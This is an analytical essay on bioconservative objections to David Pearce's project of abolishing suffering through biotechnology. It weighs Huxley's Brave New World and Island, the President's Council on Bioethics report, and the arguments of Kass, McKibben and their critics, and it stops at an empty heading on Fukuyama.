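# Bioconservative critiques of abolishing suffering, and the Brave New World objection

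## The proposal to abolish suffering, and Huxley's novel as the standard warning

The proposal to abolish suffering by biotechnology comes from transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human biological limits. The proposal's chief advocate is the British philosopher David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. He calls ending all involuntary suffering, in humans and other animals, the abolitionist project. Its opponents, the bioconservatives, reject or would tightly limit the use of biotechnology to change normal human nature, though they usually accept it as treatment for disease. They include the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the physician Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics when it reported on the subject in 2003. They argue in different ways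 that a life without suffering would be shallow, false or no longer human.

Much of the argument about abolishing suffering draws on *Brave New World* (1932), a novel by the English writer Aldous Huxley. It depicts a state whose citizens are content nearly all the time but have lost art, science, religion, family and freedom in exchange. Nicol (2007), in *Brave New World at 75*, observed that the title had become "almost a reflex" for commentators worried about biotechnology. Most early reviewers, however, thought the book alarmist, and H. G. Wells complained that Huxley had betrayed the future. Critics of Pearce now use the novel as something like a test case, because its society has got rid of most misery by technical means and hardly any reader wants to live in it.

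### What Pearce proposes

Pearce (1995), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, set out the aim of eliminating unpleasant experience from the whole living world over the next thousand years or so. He restated the case in a shorter 2007 essay, *The Abolitionist Project*, which opens his collection *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017).

Both texts start from the hedonic set-point, the partly inherited level of well-being to which a person tends to return after good or bad events. Pearce attributes this return to the hedonic treadmill, a set of negative feedbacks in the brain that dampen joy. He cites twin studies as evidence that the set-point is partly inherited. He also cites studies in which people were typically no less happy six months after an accident left them quadriplegic than they had been before it, and he adds that lottery winners and newly-weds return to their earlier level too.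 He infers that no political reform or economic growth can lift people above a ceiling set by their genes, and that even eternal youth and unlimited wealth would leave the average person feeling about as good as a hunter-gatherer did.

That last claim goes far beyond the evidence. Pearce concedes that it is hard to prove without better brain scanning, and relies instead on suicide rates, which count the most desperate people and are a poor guide to how the average person feels. But his case needs only the weaker claim that better surroundings alone will never rid people of grief, jealousy and dread.

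So he turns to the brain, and considers three routes.

The first is wireheading, direct electrical stimulation of the brain's reward centres. Rats with electrodes in these centres will press a lever to stimulate themselves for days, in preference to food, sleep or sex, and Pearce reports that the effect does not wear off. Wireheading would banish pain, but he gives two reasons against making it universal. Wireheads have no wish to raise children, so natural selection would work against the practice. Also, someone who feels equally blissful whatever happens cannot use their feelings to guide their actions. He does not rule it out for a far future in which machines take over every unpleasant task, and in 1995 he called it a legitimate choice for those who want it. But he objects to its use as the emblem of his whole programme, writing that it is one item on "a very large menu", and unfortunately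 the easiest to picture.

Designer drugs are the second route. Pearce excludes recreational drugs because they provoke the feedbacks he wants to escape. His precedent is iproniazid, which doctors gave to tuberculosis patients at an American sanatorium in the early 1950s. After a few weeks many of the patients became exceptionally happy, although most had not been depressed, and they stayed happy without rising doses. He also sees a slow onset as a safeguard, since people binge on drugs that reward them within seconds and would be much less likely to binge on one that took weeks to work. Still, he regards drugs as a stop-gap, and asks whether even the keenest abolitionist would give every child a cocktail of them for life, starting at birth.

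Pearce prefers the third route, genetic change, and above all germline engineering, which alters eggs, sperm or embryos so that later generations inherit the change. He expects parents to drive it. He thinks most would choose a higher set-point for their future child if they could, though he admits that this "isn't a rigorous argument". A small minority of people, whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic, are extremely happy nearly all the time without being manic. They respond appropriately to what happens around them, and Pearce describes them as energetic, productive and creative. He proposes that everyone should have a temperament like theirs, and that later generations should go further, perhaps by carrying extra copies of the genes involved.

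The treadmill would stay, but at a much higher level. Pearce calls the result "gradients of bliss", a range of feeling that lies wholly above neutral but still rises and falls with events, so that it can guide action. Suppose a person's mood now ranges from minus five to plus five. If the range shifted to between plus twenty and plus thirty, good news and bad news would still be ten points apart. On Pearce's account, this gap guides action regardless of the absolute level. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could still do so. Pain, anxiety and guilt would have counterparts that served the same functions without hurting.

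Hyperthymic people are decent evidence that a very high mood can coexist with good judgement. But Pearce does not claim that they never feel toothache or grief, so they are much weaker evidence about a mind with no lows at all.

Pearce ranks the abolitionist project, which aims to end suffering, above paradise engineering, which would go further by redesigning minds so that ordinary life is far happier than today's best moments. He finds that prospect wonderful but considers only the ending of suffering morally urgent. As a negative utilitarian, he thinks preventing pain should always come before creating pleasure.

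Pearce's argument for the urgency of abolishing suffering begins with Shakespeare's line that no philosopher could ever "endure the toothache patiently". While severe pain lasts, it takes priority over everything else in a person's life, including the art and friendship they rightly value. Pearce adds that *here*, *now* and *me* have no special standing in science. He concludes that any other being's agony deserves the same priority as one's own, and that once technology makes this agony optional, people are responsible if they choose to let it continue.

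A bioconservative could accept most of this argument without accepting its conclusion. The argument is persuasive because it focuses on agony, but the dispute is mostly about milder states that the project would also abolish, such as boredom, disappointment and ordinary sadness. These don't override the rest of life as a toothache does.

### Therapy and enhancement

Bioconservatives draw the line between therapy, which treats illness, and enhancement, which improves people who are not ill. The President's Council called enhancement "beyond therapy". Hardly anyone in the debate objects to relieving severe depression. Nicol shares many bioconservative worries but credits psychiatric drugs with giving people with crippling disorders a normal life that earlier generations could not have imagined. Nicol becomes uneasy only as firms market such drugs to an ever wider public.

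The distinction needs a standard of normal health, and Pearce rejects the usual one. He argued in 1995 that everyday consciousness is itself a symptom of "profound psychological ill-health", which would make his whole project therapy. In *Brave New World versus Island*, the medical ethicist Schermer (2007) objects that people interfere with natural human development all the time, including through medicine, and that nobody has made clear why some interferences are wrong and others fine.

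There is still an obvious difference between a woman who cannot get out of bed and her neighbour who would like to be more cheerful. But "normal" describes where most people's moods happen to lie, and the bioconservative has to explain why it is good for them to lie there. One way is to picture a society where people's moods have moved outside that range.

### The World State

*Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932) is set in London in the year 632 After Ford, on a calendar that starts with Henry Ford's Model T. Technicians grow embryos in bottles and sort them into five castes, from Alpha down to Epsilon. They split each fertilised egg of the three lower castes into as many as ninety-six identical embryos, and they limit the oxygen of the lowest-caste embryos to stunt their brains. Nurses let eight-month-old Deltas crawl towards books and roses, then set off sirens and send electric shocks through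 the floor. After about two hundred repetitions, the children will hate both books and roses for life. While children sleep, voices under their pillows teach them to be glad of their caste. The director of the hatchery explains that the secret of happiness is "liking what you've got to do".

The state supplies soma, a drug that makes users content whatever their situation. Soma is the best-known feature of the book, but it only relieves the discontent that breeding and conditioning have failed to prevent. When a crowd of Deltas riots, the police spray soma vapour and play a recorded speech, and within two minutes the rioters are hugging one another.

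Mustapha Mond, the World Controller for Western Europe, says the Controllers once tried a society made up only of Alphas. They settled twenty-two thousand of them on Cyprus, but nobody wanted the menial jobs, and within six years a civil war had killed nineteen thousand. The happiness of the World State therefore depends on manufacturing people who are incapable of wanting much. Those who turn out too individual for it are exiled to islands. Mond, once a gifted physicist, thinks the exiles have better company, but when he had to choose between an island and a career in government, he gave up science and chose government.

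### The right to be unhappy

Commentators most often quote a passage from chapter 17. John, whom the Londoners call the Savage, grew up on a reservation in New Mexico, where he learned from a volume of Shakespeare. After his mother dies in a soma stupor, he throws away a soma ration meant for the Deltas. This starts a riot, and the police bring him to Mond.

Mond defends soma as "Christianity without tears" because it makes people patient and forgiving, which once took years of moral effort. The Savage replies that the tears are necessary, and that in London "nothing costs enough". Mond answers that every citizen must take a monthly Violent Passion Surrogate, a flood of adrenalin that provides all the bodily benefits of fear and rage without the inconveniences. The Savage says he likes the inconveniences, and that he wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and even sin rather than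 comfort.

Mond tells the Savage, "you're claiming the right to be unhappy," and the Savage agrees. Mond then lists what else the right includes: old age and impotence, syphilis, cancer, hunger, lice, typhoid, constant dread of tomorrow, and "unspeakable pains of every kind". After a long silence, the Savage says, "I claim them all," and Mond shrugs and tells him he is welcome to them.

Mond's list is an effective debating move. The Savage asks for goods, and Mond answers with a list made up largely of diseases and deprivations that no bioconservative wants to keep. The reply works only if nobody can have the goods without the evils, such as poetry without typhoid. Mond at least professes to believe this, telling his visitors that tragedies need social instability and that people must give up high art to be happy. The Savage believes it too, which is why he claims the whole list. Pearce denies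 it. If people can have freedom, poetry and serious purposes without the pains, Mond is offering a false choice. But if some of those goods require the capacity to suffer, the Savage has a point, even if none of them requires typhoid.

Bertrand Russell, reviewing the novel under the title "We Don't Want to Be Happy", wrote that he could at moments make himself *think* the World State was an improvement on the present but could never make himself *feel* it. Nicol quotes his suggestion that people do not value happiness as much as they sometimes suppose. That is one explanation for the revulsion, but the World State also poisons embryos, electrocutes babies and bans Shakespeare, and a reader may recoil from any of these without having a view about happiness.

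The book doesn't simply take the Savage's side either. He withdraws to a lighthouse, punishes his own body and hangs himself. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley wrote that the story's most serious defect was giving the Savage only two choices, an insane life in Utopia or a primitive life in the village that was "hardly less queer and abnormal".

### *Island*

Huxley supplied a third alternative in his last novel, *Island* (1962). A shipwrecked journalist discovers Pala, where a Buddhist king and a Scottish doctor founded a society that has flourished for 120 years. The Palanese also use a mind-altering drug, moksha-medicine, whose name means "liberation", but most take it only a few times a year. *Where East Meets West in Harmony* (2014), a study of the novel, quotes a passage that compares the drug's effects to those of prayer and fasting as a preparation for mystical experience.

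Schermer contrasts soma, which people take to escape from themselves and from anything unpleasant, with moksha-medicine, which the Palanese in *Island* take to understand themselves better and to face the fact that they will die. Schermer complains that the ethical literature citing *Brave New World* as a warning never mentions *Island*, and so treats one of Huxley's two pictures of such drugs as the only one. One example is the Council's own report, which uses soma to illustrate happiness separated from a good life.

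Schermer also doubts that soma is the underlying problem even in the first novel. Bernard Marx, a discontented Alpha, refuses it because he would rather be "myself and nasty". For Lenina Crowne, the cheerful woman he is with, taking soma is in character. The state harmed her much earlier, by raising her without the capacity to question its values, and her use of the drug is a symptom of that upbringing. On this reading, a drug's moral meaning depends heavily on the society around it, and the novel is poor evidence against mood-changing drugs as such.

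Huxley's other writings fit this reading fairly well. In a later essay quoted by The Marginalian (2014), he predicted that future dictators would take away people's freedom and give them in exchange a drug-induced happiness that would feel as real as any other kind. He objects there to the loss of liberty and accepts that the happiness is genuine. He also did not consistently oppose biological control. According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Huxley, Aldous*, his non-fiction of the 1930s came close to advocating the sterilisation of people he considered unfit.

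None of this makes Huxley an ally of Pearce, because the Palanese in *Island* have not abolished suffering and do not try to. They regard pain and death as part of any human life and teach their children how to face them. *Island* has also persuaded few critics as a novel, and both Nicol and the SF Encyclopedia find its utopia unconvincing.

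## Kass and the President's Council: feeling should answer to life

Kass sees danger in the World State's happiness itself, not only in its methods. His essay "Preventing a Brave New World", reprinted in *The Ethics of Cloning*, his testimony to a House subcommittee (Kass, 2001), argues that people could reach the same condition without Controllers. Free markets, liberal democracy and compassion would be enough, he wrote, because Huxley's dystopia "goes with, rather than against, the human grain" and supplies what people already want, such as health, comfort and peace of mind.

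Most of the essay argues for banning human cloning, and Kass spends only a few paragraphs on the novel. He observes that its citizens have got rid of anxiety, guilt and grief and have become "souls without loves or longings". He does not explain in the essay why losing grief should mean losing love. The fullest explanation came two years later in the Council's report.

### The Council and its chairman

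President George W. Bush announced the Council in August 2001, in a televised address on stem-cell research, and chose Kass to head it. An editor's note to an article by Kass and Callahan (2001) called him an "eloquent and outspoken opponent of human cloning". The Council's members were scientists, physicians and scholars in the humanities, and Fukuyama was one of them. The Council published its report on enhancement in October 2003. *Beyond Therapy* (President's Council on Bioethics, 2003) covers children, performance and ageing, then memory and mood in its fifth chapter, "Happy Souls".

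Kass had already presented much of the argument under his own name. His discussion paper *Beyond Therapy* (Kass, 2003), which had the same main title as the report, went to the Council's members in January 2003 with a note that it did not represent the Council's official views. That spring he published the essay "Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls" (Kass, 2003), again speaking only for himself. Parts of the essay and the report are nearly identical, including a joke about a diner who complains that the food is contaminated and the portions are too small. A sympathetic reviewer in *Commentary* called Kass's imprint on the report "deep and unmistakable".

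In the essay, Kass gives up the line between therapy and enhancement as a moral test. He points out that if doctors bring short people up to average height, people who used to be average become short and can ask for growth hormone too. He would rather ask directly which uses of biotechnology are good or bad. When the President's Council on Bioethics discussed his paper, one member, Charles Krauthammer, told him that he had "disarmed" himself by giving up the distinction. Krauthammer had a point, because a critic who cannot object that someone isn't ill needs another reason to object when a drug makes that person happier.

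### Happiness, fitting feeling and motive

Kass and his colleagues find that reason in their account of happiness. The Council follows Aristotle in treating happiness as the activity of a "well-functioning and self-aware soul". It uses "soul" to mean the powers of mind and heart, with no theological meaning. Pleasure accompanies this activity but cannot replace it. The members write that people do not want the pleasure of playing baseball without playing baseball, or the satisfaction of having learned something without knowing anything.

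On this account, a feeling should be fitting as a response, meaning that it suits the event in kind and degree. It should also be what the Council calls efficacious as a motive, meaning that it leads a person towards a good life or helps them keep one. Shame after telling a lie is fitting because lying is shameful, and efficacious because it discourages the next lie. The members compare such feelings to the pain that makes people pull a hand off a hot stove.

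A drug could make someone content when their life gives them no reason to be, or remove the discontent that would have made them change that life. The Council calls the result a fraudulent happiness. It adds that people form their identities through daily dealings with others and with events they did not plan, so a mood that did not respond to those events would weaken their identities too.

The Council's clearest example is a young man at a party who has taken Ecstasy and tells a young woman that he loves her and wants to marry her. He means it, and he feels just as he might if he had really fallen in love. The Council still calls the feeling "doubly fake", because nothing about her inspired it and he is not in his right mind. Kass's essay gives a similar example of an invented drug, "erotogenin", which perfectly mimics falling in love.

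The example is convincing, but it doesn't carry over easily to mood in general. Love is for a particular person, and the young man has no grounds for his. A cheerful disposition is not about anyone or anything in particular, so it is harder to say what would make it false. The Council accepts part of this. It says that SSRIs, the antidepressants that include Prozac, "cannot implant a groundless emotion", though they can gradually produce a background sense of well-being in someone whose life is going badly. The baseball example is good evidence that people value the activity as well as the pleasure, but a brighter mood might leave them playing just as much baseball, or more.

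### The witness who blunts his memory

The Council illustrates an unfitting memory with an imagined man who sees a shocking murder. He fears that the images will haunt him, so he immediately takes propranolol, a heart drug that blocks the action of adrenaline, or some stronger successor. His brain then stores the murder as an ordinary, emotionally neutral event. People judge what an experience meant partly by how they feel when they remember it, so he may come to think the murder more tolerable than it was. Asked about it later, he might say, "Yes, I was there. But it wasn't so terrible."

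The Council based the case on real experiments. In 1994 Larry Cahill and his colleagues showed volunteers a series of slides and explained them with either a dull story or a tragic one. An hour beforehand, half the volunteers had received propranolol and half a placebo. Volunteers on propranolol who heard the tragic story found it extremely sad at the time, but two weeks later they remembered it with no more emotion than people who had heard the dull story. Only the placebo group showed the usual improvement in memory for a tragic story.

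In 2002 Roger Pitman and his colleagues tried propranolol on emergency-room patients, most of whom had been in car accidents. The patients took the drug or a placebo within six hours of the trauma and for ten more days. One month after the trauma, the propranolol group had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). At three months the two groups had similar symptoms, although the propranolol group reacted less strongly to mental images of the event.

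These studies are weak support for the story of the witness. Pitman's was a pilot, which the Council calls "very preliminary", and its effect on symptoms had disappeared by three months. As the Council describes them, neither experiment measured whether anyone came to think the event *less bad*, which is the change the argument depends on. The Council also notes that doctors have long given such drugs to heart patients without seeing memory defects or personality change as major side effects. It replies that the effect may appear only after the surge of adrenaline that a horrifying experience causes.

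The claim about motive has better evidence. People with damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain that strengthens emotional memories, often recall frightening events without the fear, and they have trouble learning to avoid danger. Fear evidently helps people learn to avoid danger. But amygdala damage impairs people much more than ten days of propranolol does.

The Council's own account of memory also gives reason to doubt that dulling feeling dulls judgement. The Council observes that as people age, their memories become less vivid, but the significance of those memories may become clearer. A widow of eighty can think about a death fifty years earlier without crying and still understand what she lost. If time can make a memory less painful without removing its meaning, a drug might do so too. The Council would reply that the widow has had fifty years to fit the death into the rest of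 her life, while the witness has had no time. This is a reason to worry about drugs that people take within hours of the event, before anyone can tell who would have recovered without them.

The Council raises two further worries about such drugs that do not depend on the witness's own happiness. The first is that other people need someone to remember atrocities such as the Holocaust, a duty the Council admits falls unfairly on the survivors. The second is that an attacker would have an interest in dulling his own guilt and his victim's sense of having been wronged. Both worries seem sound, but they concern justice and public memory. A society could address them by restricting a few uses of the drugs, so they are not objections to a generally happier population.

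### Augustine's grief

In his *Confessions*, Augustine describes closing his dead mother's eyes and forcing back his tears. Annoyed that human things had such power over him, he writes, "with a new sorrow I sorrowed for my sorrow". The Council asks whether his physician should have offered him a mood brightener, had one been available. With it, Augustine would still have mourned, but less painfully, and he might have turned more easily to the religious matters he cared about most.

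The Council thinks he would have lost something. It argues that people who suffer "less than we should" risk giving the dead less significance than they deserve and failing to appreciate how deeply they loved them. It writes that "nothing hurts only if nothing matters" and, more strongly in the sixth chapter, that "if one cannot grieve, one has not truly loved."

Augustine is an awkward example for this view, because he thought his grief was excessive. The Council disagrees with him and calls his sadness the humanly fitting response, but it gives no standard for judging that his grief was the right amount and that somewhat milder grief would have been too little.

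Gilbert Meilaender, a member sympathetic to Kass, had raised this difficulty when the Council debated the draft in January 2003. He asked what was so bad about simply having joy. Kass answered that if a drug made someone feel joy at the World Trade Center disaster, people would find it grotesque. Meilaender then brought up the Stoics, ancient philosophers who trained themselves to stay calm whatever happened. Kass replied that the Stoics also tried to fit their feelings to the truth, but "they just don't see the world in the same way". His reply describes the Stoics fairly, but it means people must agree about what matters before they can agree about which feelings fit.

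Nearly everyone can see that joy at a massacre is the wrong kind of feeling. Augustine on a mood brightener would have had the right kind of feeling, only less of it. Healthy people already differ greatly in how hard they grieve, and hardly anyone concludes that the calmer ones loved less. So it is plausible that love requires some capacity for sorrow, at least for human beings as they are now, but not that milder sorrow means weaker love.

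### Sally on Prozac

Sally was a patient of the psychiatrist Peter Kramer, whose book *Listening to Prozac* the Council draws on heavily. Her parents were depressed and inhibited, and an uncle had sexually abused her. At forty-one she was desperate, had no close friends and had been stuck in the same job for eighteen years. On Prozac she became calmer and more confident. She negotiated a promotion, dated several men and married one of them. She said the drug had let her true personality emerge. When her doctor suggested stopping it for a while, she flatly refused.

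Sally's feelings were fitting by any ordinary standard. She was happy about a husband and a better job, and the Council says that Prozac enabled her to do the things that made her happy, rather than making her happy itself. The Council calls it "wrong and unfair" to say that people like her live falsely. But it is still uneasy about her identity, and imagines her husband wondering whether he would love her if she stopped taking the drug, and whether she would still be Sally.

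Kramer thinks Prozac gave Sally the inner state of someone "born with a different genome" and brought up in a kinder world. Many psychiatrists disagree and think she was simply ill and got better. The Council largely agrees with Kramer. People with fortunate genes and favourable surroundings already have a healthy foundation below which their despair seldom falls, and the Council suggests that SSRIs may provide the same kind of foundation.

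This concession is damaging, because nobody accuses naturally cheerful people of fraudulent happiness or tells their spouses to wonder whom they married. If Sally's new disposition is like theirs, the remaining objection is that she got it from a pill at forty-one. That may matter to someone who values continuity with their earlier self. But a child born with a sunny temperament has no earlier self, so the objection has little force against germline engineering, Pearce's preferred route.

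Kass saw this problem in the January debate, when Meilaender asked how the argument applied to genetic changes made before a person could act at all. Kass admitted that the question "makes trouble for the point of view that I'm taking". Everyone starts life with equipment they did not choose and do not understand, and some of his staff had pointed out that it would make no difference to the person whether nature, God or genetic engineers had supplied it. Kass replied only that people still partly understand their lives, and would lose some of that understanding by handing more of themselves over to forces they don't understand.

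The sixth chapter develops this reply. The Council argues that when a loved one's arrival brightens someone's mood, the change makes sense to that person, whereas a drug works on a passive subject who need not know how or why. But people rarely know why they wake up cheerful some days and gloomy on others. Sally could also explain her new happiness quite well by pointing to her marriage and promotion.

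The Council's discussion of SSRIs is weakest in its evidence about how the drugs affect healthy people. The Council reports that, according to users and their doctors, sadness and anger diminish without disappearing, and rejection hurts less and for a shorter time. It adds in a footnote that the drugs might shrink the whole range of emotion, "raising the floor but lowering the ceiling". That would be a loss, because a person with a narrower range would respond less to good news as well as bad. But the Council offers this only as a possibility, and concedes that there has been relatively little academic research on people who are not severely ill.

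The Council is also not quite consistent about empathy. It states that SSRIs do not impart or remove empathy and have no direct effect on conscience, but elsewhere it worries that by dulling people's own pain, the drugs may make them less able to empathise with the misery of others. Such an indirect effect is possible, but the Council gives no evidence for it.

### Soma and the need for felt lack

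The Council's last main claim is that "to be capable of aspiration, one must know and feel lack." A drug that guaranteed self-esteem whatever a person did would remove the reason to improve, and someone with complete peace of mind would have little reason to risk it by falling in love or attempting something difficult.

The Council's example of such a drug is soma, which it describes as like cocaine without the side effects or addiction, and which it says "completely severs feeling from living". Huxley's citizens are incapable of yearning, even for a fuller life, though Schermer would blame their upbringing rather than the drug. The Council does not claim that existing drugs are like soma. It says that SSRIs do not completely separate feeling from life, and that in many patients they probably reconnect the two.

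Soma is a fair warning about contentment that nothing can disturb, which Pearce also rejects as a general ideal when he discusses wireheading. In its wider claim, the Council conflates *knowing* that one lacks something with *suffering* from the lack. A happy amateur pianist can know that she plays Schubert badly and practise for years because she would love to play him well. The Council itself grants that painful emotions may improve people only "if they do not crush us". Sally's had kept her in one job for eighteen years before she took Prozac, and she aimed higher once she felt better. Pearce offers gradients of bliss as his answer to the harder question of whether a mind with no painful feelings at all would still strive.

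### What the Council does not claim

Kass's rhetoric in 2001 was fierce, but the Council's report is much milder. It says its arguments are grounds for "unease about" mood-elevating drugs, not "rejection of" them. It calls SSRIs true medicines of great benefit and sees no nobility in major depression, or even in protracted grief after the death of a spouse or child. It wants doctors to use mood brighteners sparingly, to help people who cannot otherwise feel joy at joyful events and sadness at sad ones. In the January debate Kass went further and said that if something could be done for Eeyore, the gloomy donkey in *Winnie-the-Pooh*, he "wouldn't be averse to doing it". Because Eeyore has no diagnosis, this remark gives Pearce a strong precedent.

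Many critics of enhancement appeal to respect for "the given", the idea that human powers are partly a gift and not raw material to redesign. In the sixth chapter, the Council welcomes this attitude as a cure for arrogance, but admits that nature's gifts also include smallpox, malaria and cancer. It concludes that people cannot use respect for the given to decide which gifts to accept and which to fight. Michael Sandel, the member who had pressed the idea hardest, agreed in the January debate and said that each case needs its own moral inquiry. Kass and his colleagues therefore cannot defend sorrow merely because it is natural. They have to show that it is good for something, so their case depends on the arguments about fitting feeling and motive.

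### Two critics, from opposite sides

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan thought the Council's whole case failed. He debated its report in *Straining Their Brains* (Caplan and McHugh 2004) with the psychiatrist Paul McHugh, a Council member who defended it. Caplan read the Council as saying that people must earn their happiness, and asked whether it was channelling its Puritan ancestors. He noted that by some estimates nearly 1.5 million Americans had undergone laser eye surgery, and said he had never met one who felt that the better vision was fraudulent because a laser had produced it. He added that people also enjoy winning the lottery, and having friends who like them even though they cheat at cards. On character, he argued that new technology changes where people show virtue without destroying it, since a helicopter pilot who evacuates the wounded under fire needs as much courage as an infantryman.

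Caplan is right that happiness need not be earned, and the Council sometimes writes as if it must be. But his examples don't answer the Council's argument that feelings should fit what happens in people's lives. A lottery winner has something to be happy about, and better eyesight helps people see the world more accurately. The Council worries about people feeling as happy as lottery winners on the day they lose their jobs.

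McHugh's best example comes from his own practice. A young woman, depressed after several boyfriends had left her saying "I'm not ready", asked him for drugs to lift her mood and make her more relaxed around men. McHugh told her nothing was wrong with her. She had expected intimacy to lead to commitment, and he thought her boyfriends were the ones behaving unnaturally. He sent her to a therapist to help her handle such men differently. A pill might well have helped her put up with a situation she had good reason to change, whatever one thinks of McHugh's views on courtship. But her low mood alone had not guided her well, because it had led her to blame her own character, and she needed a psychiatrist to tell her otherwise. Caplan accepted that doctors should not hand out pills for every disappointment, but he blamed medicine's excessive deference to patients' wishes rather than enhancement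 itself.

The political scientist Peter Lawler shared the Council's moral outlook but doubted its prediction. In *Restless Souls* (2004), he argued that mood control is "mission impossible" because nobody will ever completely understand the human soul. He claimed that every earlier technical attempt to make people more at home in the world has left them more homeless, and that this one will too. In his view, people who depend on pills for happiness will worry about the dependence, and employers and customers will expect them to be cheerful. Shy people will face pressure to take drugs for shyness. He expected souls that were "more fractured, not flat or whole", and saw no reason to fear that anyone could produce a Brave New World.

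The social pressure that Lawler describes is plausible, and the Council fears it too. His claim of impossibility is much weaker, because it rests on a sweeping generalisation about modern history and Pearce's hyperthymic people are evidence against it. Lawler's objection also undermines the Council's. If he is right, the drugs will leave people anxious and unsatisfied and will never produce the contentment that Kass fears.

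## McKibben and Fukuyama on altering human nature

Kass conceded that his argument is harder to make when the change comes before birth, because a newborn has no earlier self to lose. McKibben thinks the harm is greatest in that case. He objects to germline engineering for any trait, including happiness, because he believes it takes away the child's ability to choose how to live. Fukuyama's objection is mainly political. He holds that human rights depend on human nature, and that redesigning human nature therefore puts those rights at risk.

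### The happy sixteen-year-old

In *Enough* (2003), McKibben imagines a sixteen-year-old girl who is "unaccountably happy". She may be falling in love for the first time, or her body may be producing more serotonin because of an artificial chromosome her parents bought when she was an embryo. McKibben is sure she will wonder which it is. If her parents also paid for extra intelligence, she won't know whether even the wondering is hers. He concludes that her parents have robbed her of her last chance to give her life meaning.

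He says "last" because he thinks technology has already taken the others. In a review of *Enough*, Chessa (2004) explains that McKibben believes church, village, family and nature once gave people's lives a context, and that modern people can find meaning only as individuals who make their own choices. An engineered child would lose that source of meaning too. She could take little pride in her school results, because she would know her parents had "specced" her for them. If she failed, she could blame only her own lack of will.

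McKibben (2003) illustrates the loss of choice in *Design-a-kid* with a suggestion from Gregory Stock, an advocate of genetic engineering, that a devout parent might want a child who was even more religious. McKibben asks what such a child would be obeying, apart from the proteins in its own brain. He grants that all parents try to mould their children, but argues that children grow up largely by rebelling and cannot easily rebel against their own cells. He compares the procedure to drugging a child from birth, and remarks that part of the blessing of Prozac is that people can stop taking it. He thinks every later generation would lose its freedom too. In a line from his book quoted in Salon's *Faster! Stronger! Less human!*, he says that although parents may call engineering their own free choice, their child is the one "left without any choice at all".

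McKibben thinks parents would lose their freedom as well. George Gessert, who reviewed *Enough* for *Leonardo*, describes the arms race McKibben predicts. Each year's babies would outclass the last year's, and parents who refused to take part would seem neglectful. Older children would seem outdated, and some parents would regret what they had bought.

McKibben accepts that engineered people may not feel sad and may not want anyone to free them. But they would lack the inner conflict, such as a marathon runner's doubts at mile 23, that he thinks makes people human. They would resemble Huxley's citizens, who like what they have to do.

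One of McKibben's own examples weakens his argument, however. The geneticist Dean Hamer imagined a couple, Syd and Kayla, who choose their unborn daughter's temperament but decline to set her "happiness rheostat" too high, because they want her to mourn deaths and rejoice at births. These are the fitting feelings that the Council feared people would lose. McKibben can still object that the couple are choosing for their daughter, but he can't object that the happiness they choose is false.

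### Chance and design

The journalist Ronald Bailey, in *Enough already*, calls McKibben's claim about choice "exactly backward". He argues that if genes programme people, then chance has already programmed everyone without their consent. He accuses McKibben of treating people as puppets of their DNA. Bailey expects cheap genetic tests to make people freer, because those who learn how their genes affect their temperament can use drugs or training to change it. Presumably the engineered girl could also look for a drug to lower her high spirits if she came to dislike them, which makes McKibben's contrast with Prozac less stark.

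Chessa reaches a similar conclusion. A gifted pianist whose parents bought no genetic enhancement could also worry that her genes deserve the credit for her playing, yet people who know that genes shape them do not seem to suffer much from it. So the harm McKibben describes would come from genetic determinism, whoever or whatever selected the genes. Chessa allows that knowing somebody designed you, or living with the expectations of parents who paid for a result, may cause a further harm, but objects that McKibben never develops this argument.

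That further harm deserves more weight than Bailey gives it. A child whose parents paid for piety, unlike one who is pious by chance, lives with people who wanted one particular life for her and arranged her brain to produce it. Gessert gives a real example of what such parents can do. The poet Edith Sitwell had a slight curvature of the spine, and her father, who would tolerate no imperfection in his children, had her encased in a steel frame that caused her excruciating pain.

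But this complaint applies much better to engineered piety than to engineered happiness. Parents who choose a high happiness set-point for their daughter have not decided whether she becomes a nun, a banker or a marathon runner. Despair rules out more ways of living than cheerfulness does, as Sally's eighteen years in one job suggest. McKibben's example also relies heavily on the word "unaccountably". If the girl is happy when she sees the boy and less happy when he ignores her, she can account for her mood as well as any other sixteen-year-old can.

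Gessert criticises McKibben's view of the self. McKibben never uses the word "soul", but Gessert thinks he has one in mind, an unchanging essence that providence gives to each person and that engineering would destroy. Gessert calls this idea "nostalgic and dubious". He points out that Buddhist civilisations have flourished without it, and without epidemics of meaninglessness. This is a good reply to the claim that engineered people would be like robots, but a weaker one to the arms race argument, which Gessert takes seriously and which doesn't depend on any theory of the self.

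### Where McKibben would stop

In *Design-a-kid*, McKibben welcomes somatic gene therapy, which puts healthy genes into a patient's body without altering what the patient's children inherit. He also accepts screening embryos for cystic fibrosis or early-onset Alzheimer's disease. But he rejects germline engineering even to prevent disease, because he sees "no obvious line between repair and improvement". Salon's reviewer answered that societies draw such lines all the time, for example between abortion at three months and at eight months.

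McKibben is not consistent about this. According to Chessa, he admits that the line between screening out disease and screening out merely disappointing traits is unclear too, yet he trusts society to respect it. The best defence of treating screening and editing differently is that screening can only select among embryos a couple has already made, whereas editing could in principle add anything.

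Enthusiasts for engineering human nature say that nobody can stop it, since human beings always push on. McKibben replies that the ability to refuse sets people apart from other animals. The beavers behind his house rush to block trickling water whenever they hear it, but people sometimes decide against a dam, and in 1999 the US government blew one up on the Kennebec River in Maine to let fish through. *Enough* adds three historical cases: the Amish, China's abandonment of sea trade in 1424, and Japan's outlawing of firearms in the early 1600s. These are evidence that a society can refuse for a while. But China later resumed sea trade, Japan took up guns again, and the Amish live inside a much larger country that continues to develop new technology.

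McKibben has little to say about suffering itself. In *Germline Warfare*, The Nation's sympathetic reviewer thought the book's hardest challenge might come from the suffering that people inflict on others, and asked McKibben whether he had ever considered re-engineering the species to prevent it. McKibben answered that "we remain a sweet, interesting, intriguing species" with plenty of room to improve within its biological limits. This expresses an affection that a victim of one of the massacres the reviewer had in mind might not share, and it gives Pearce no reason to think the suffering is justified.

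### Fukuyama on Huxley's happy citizens

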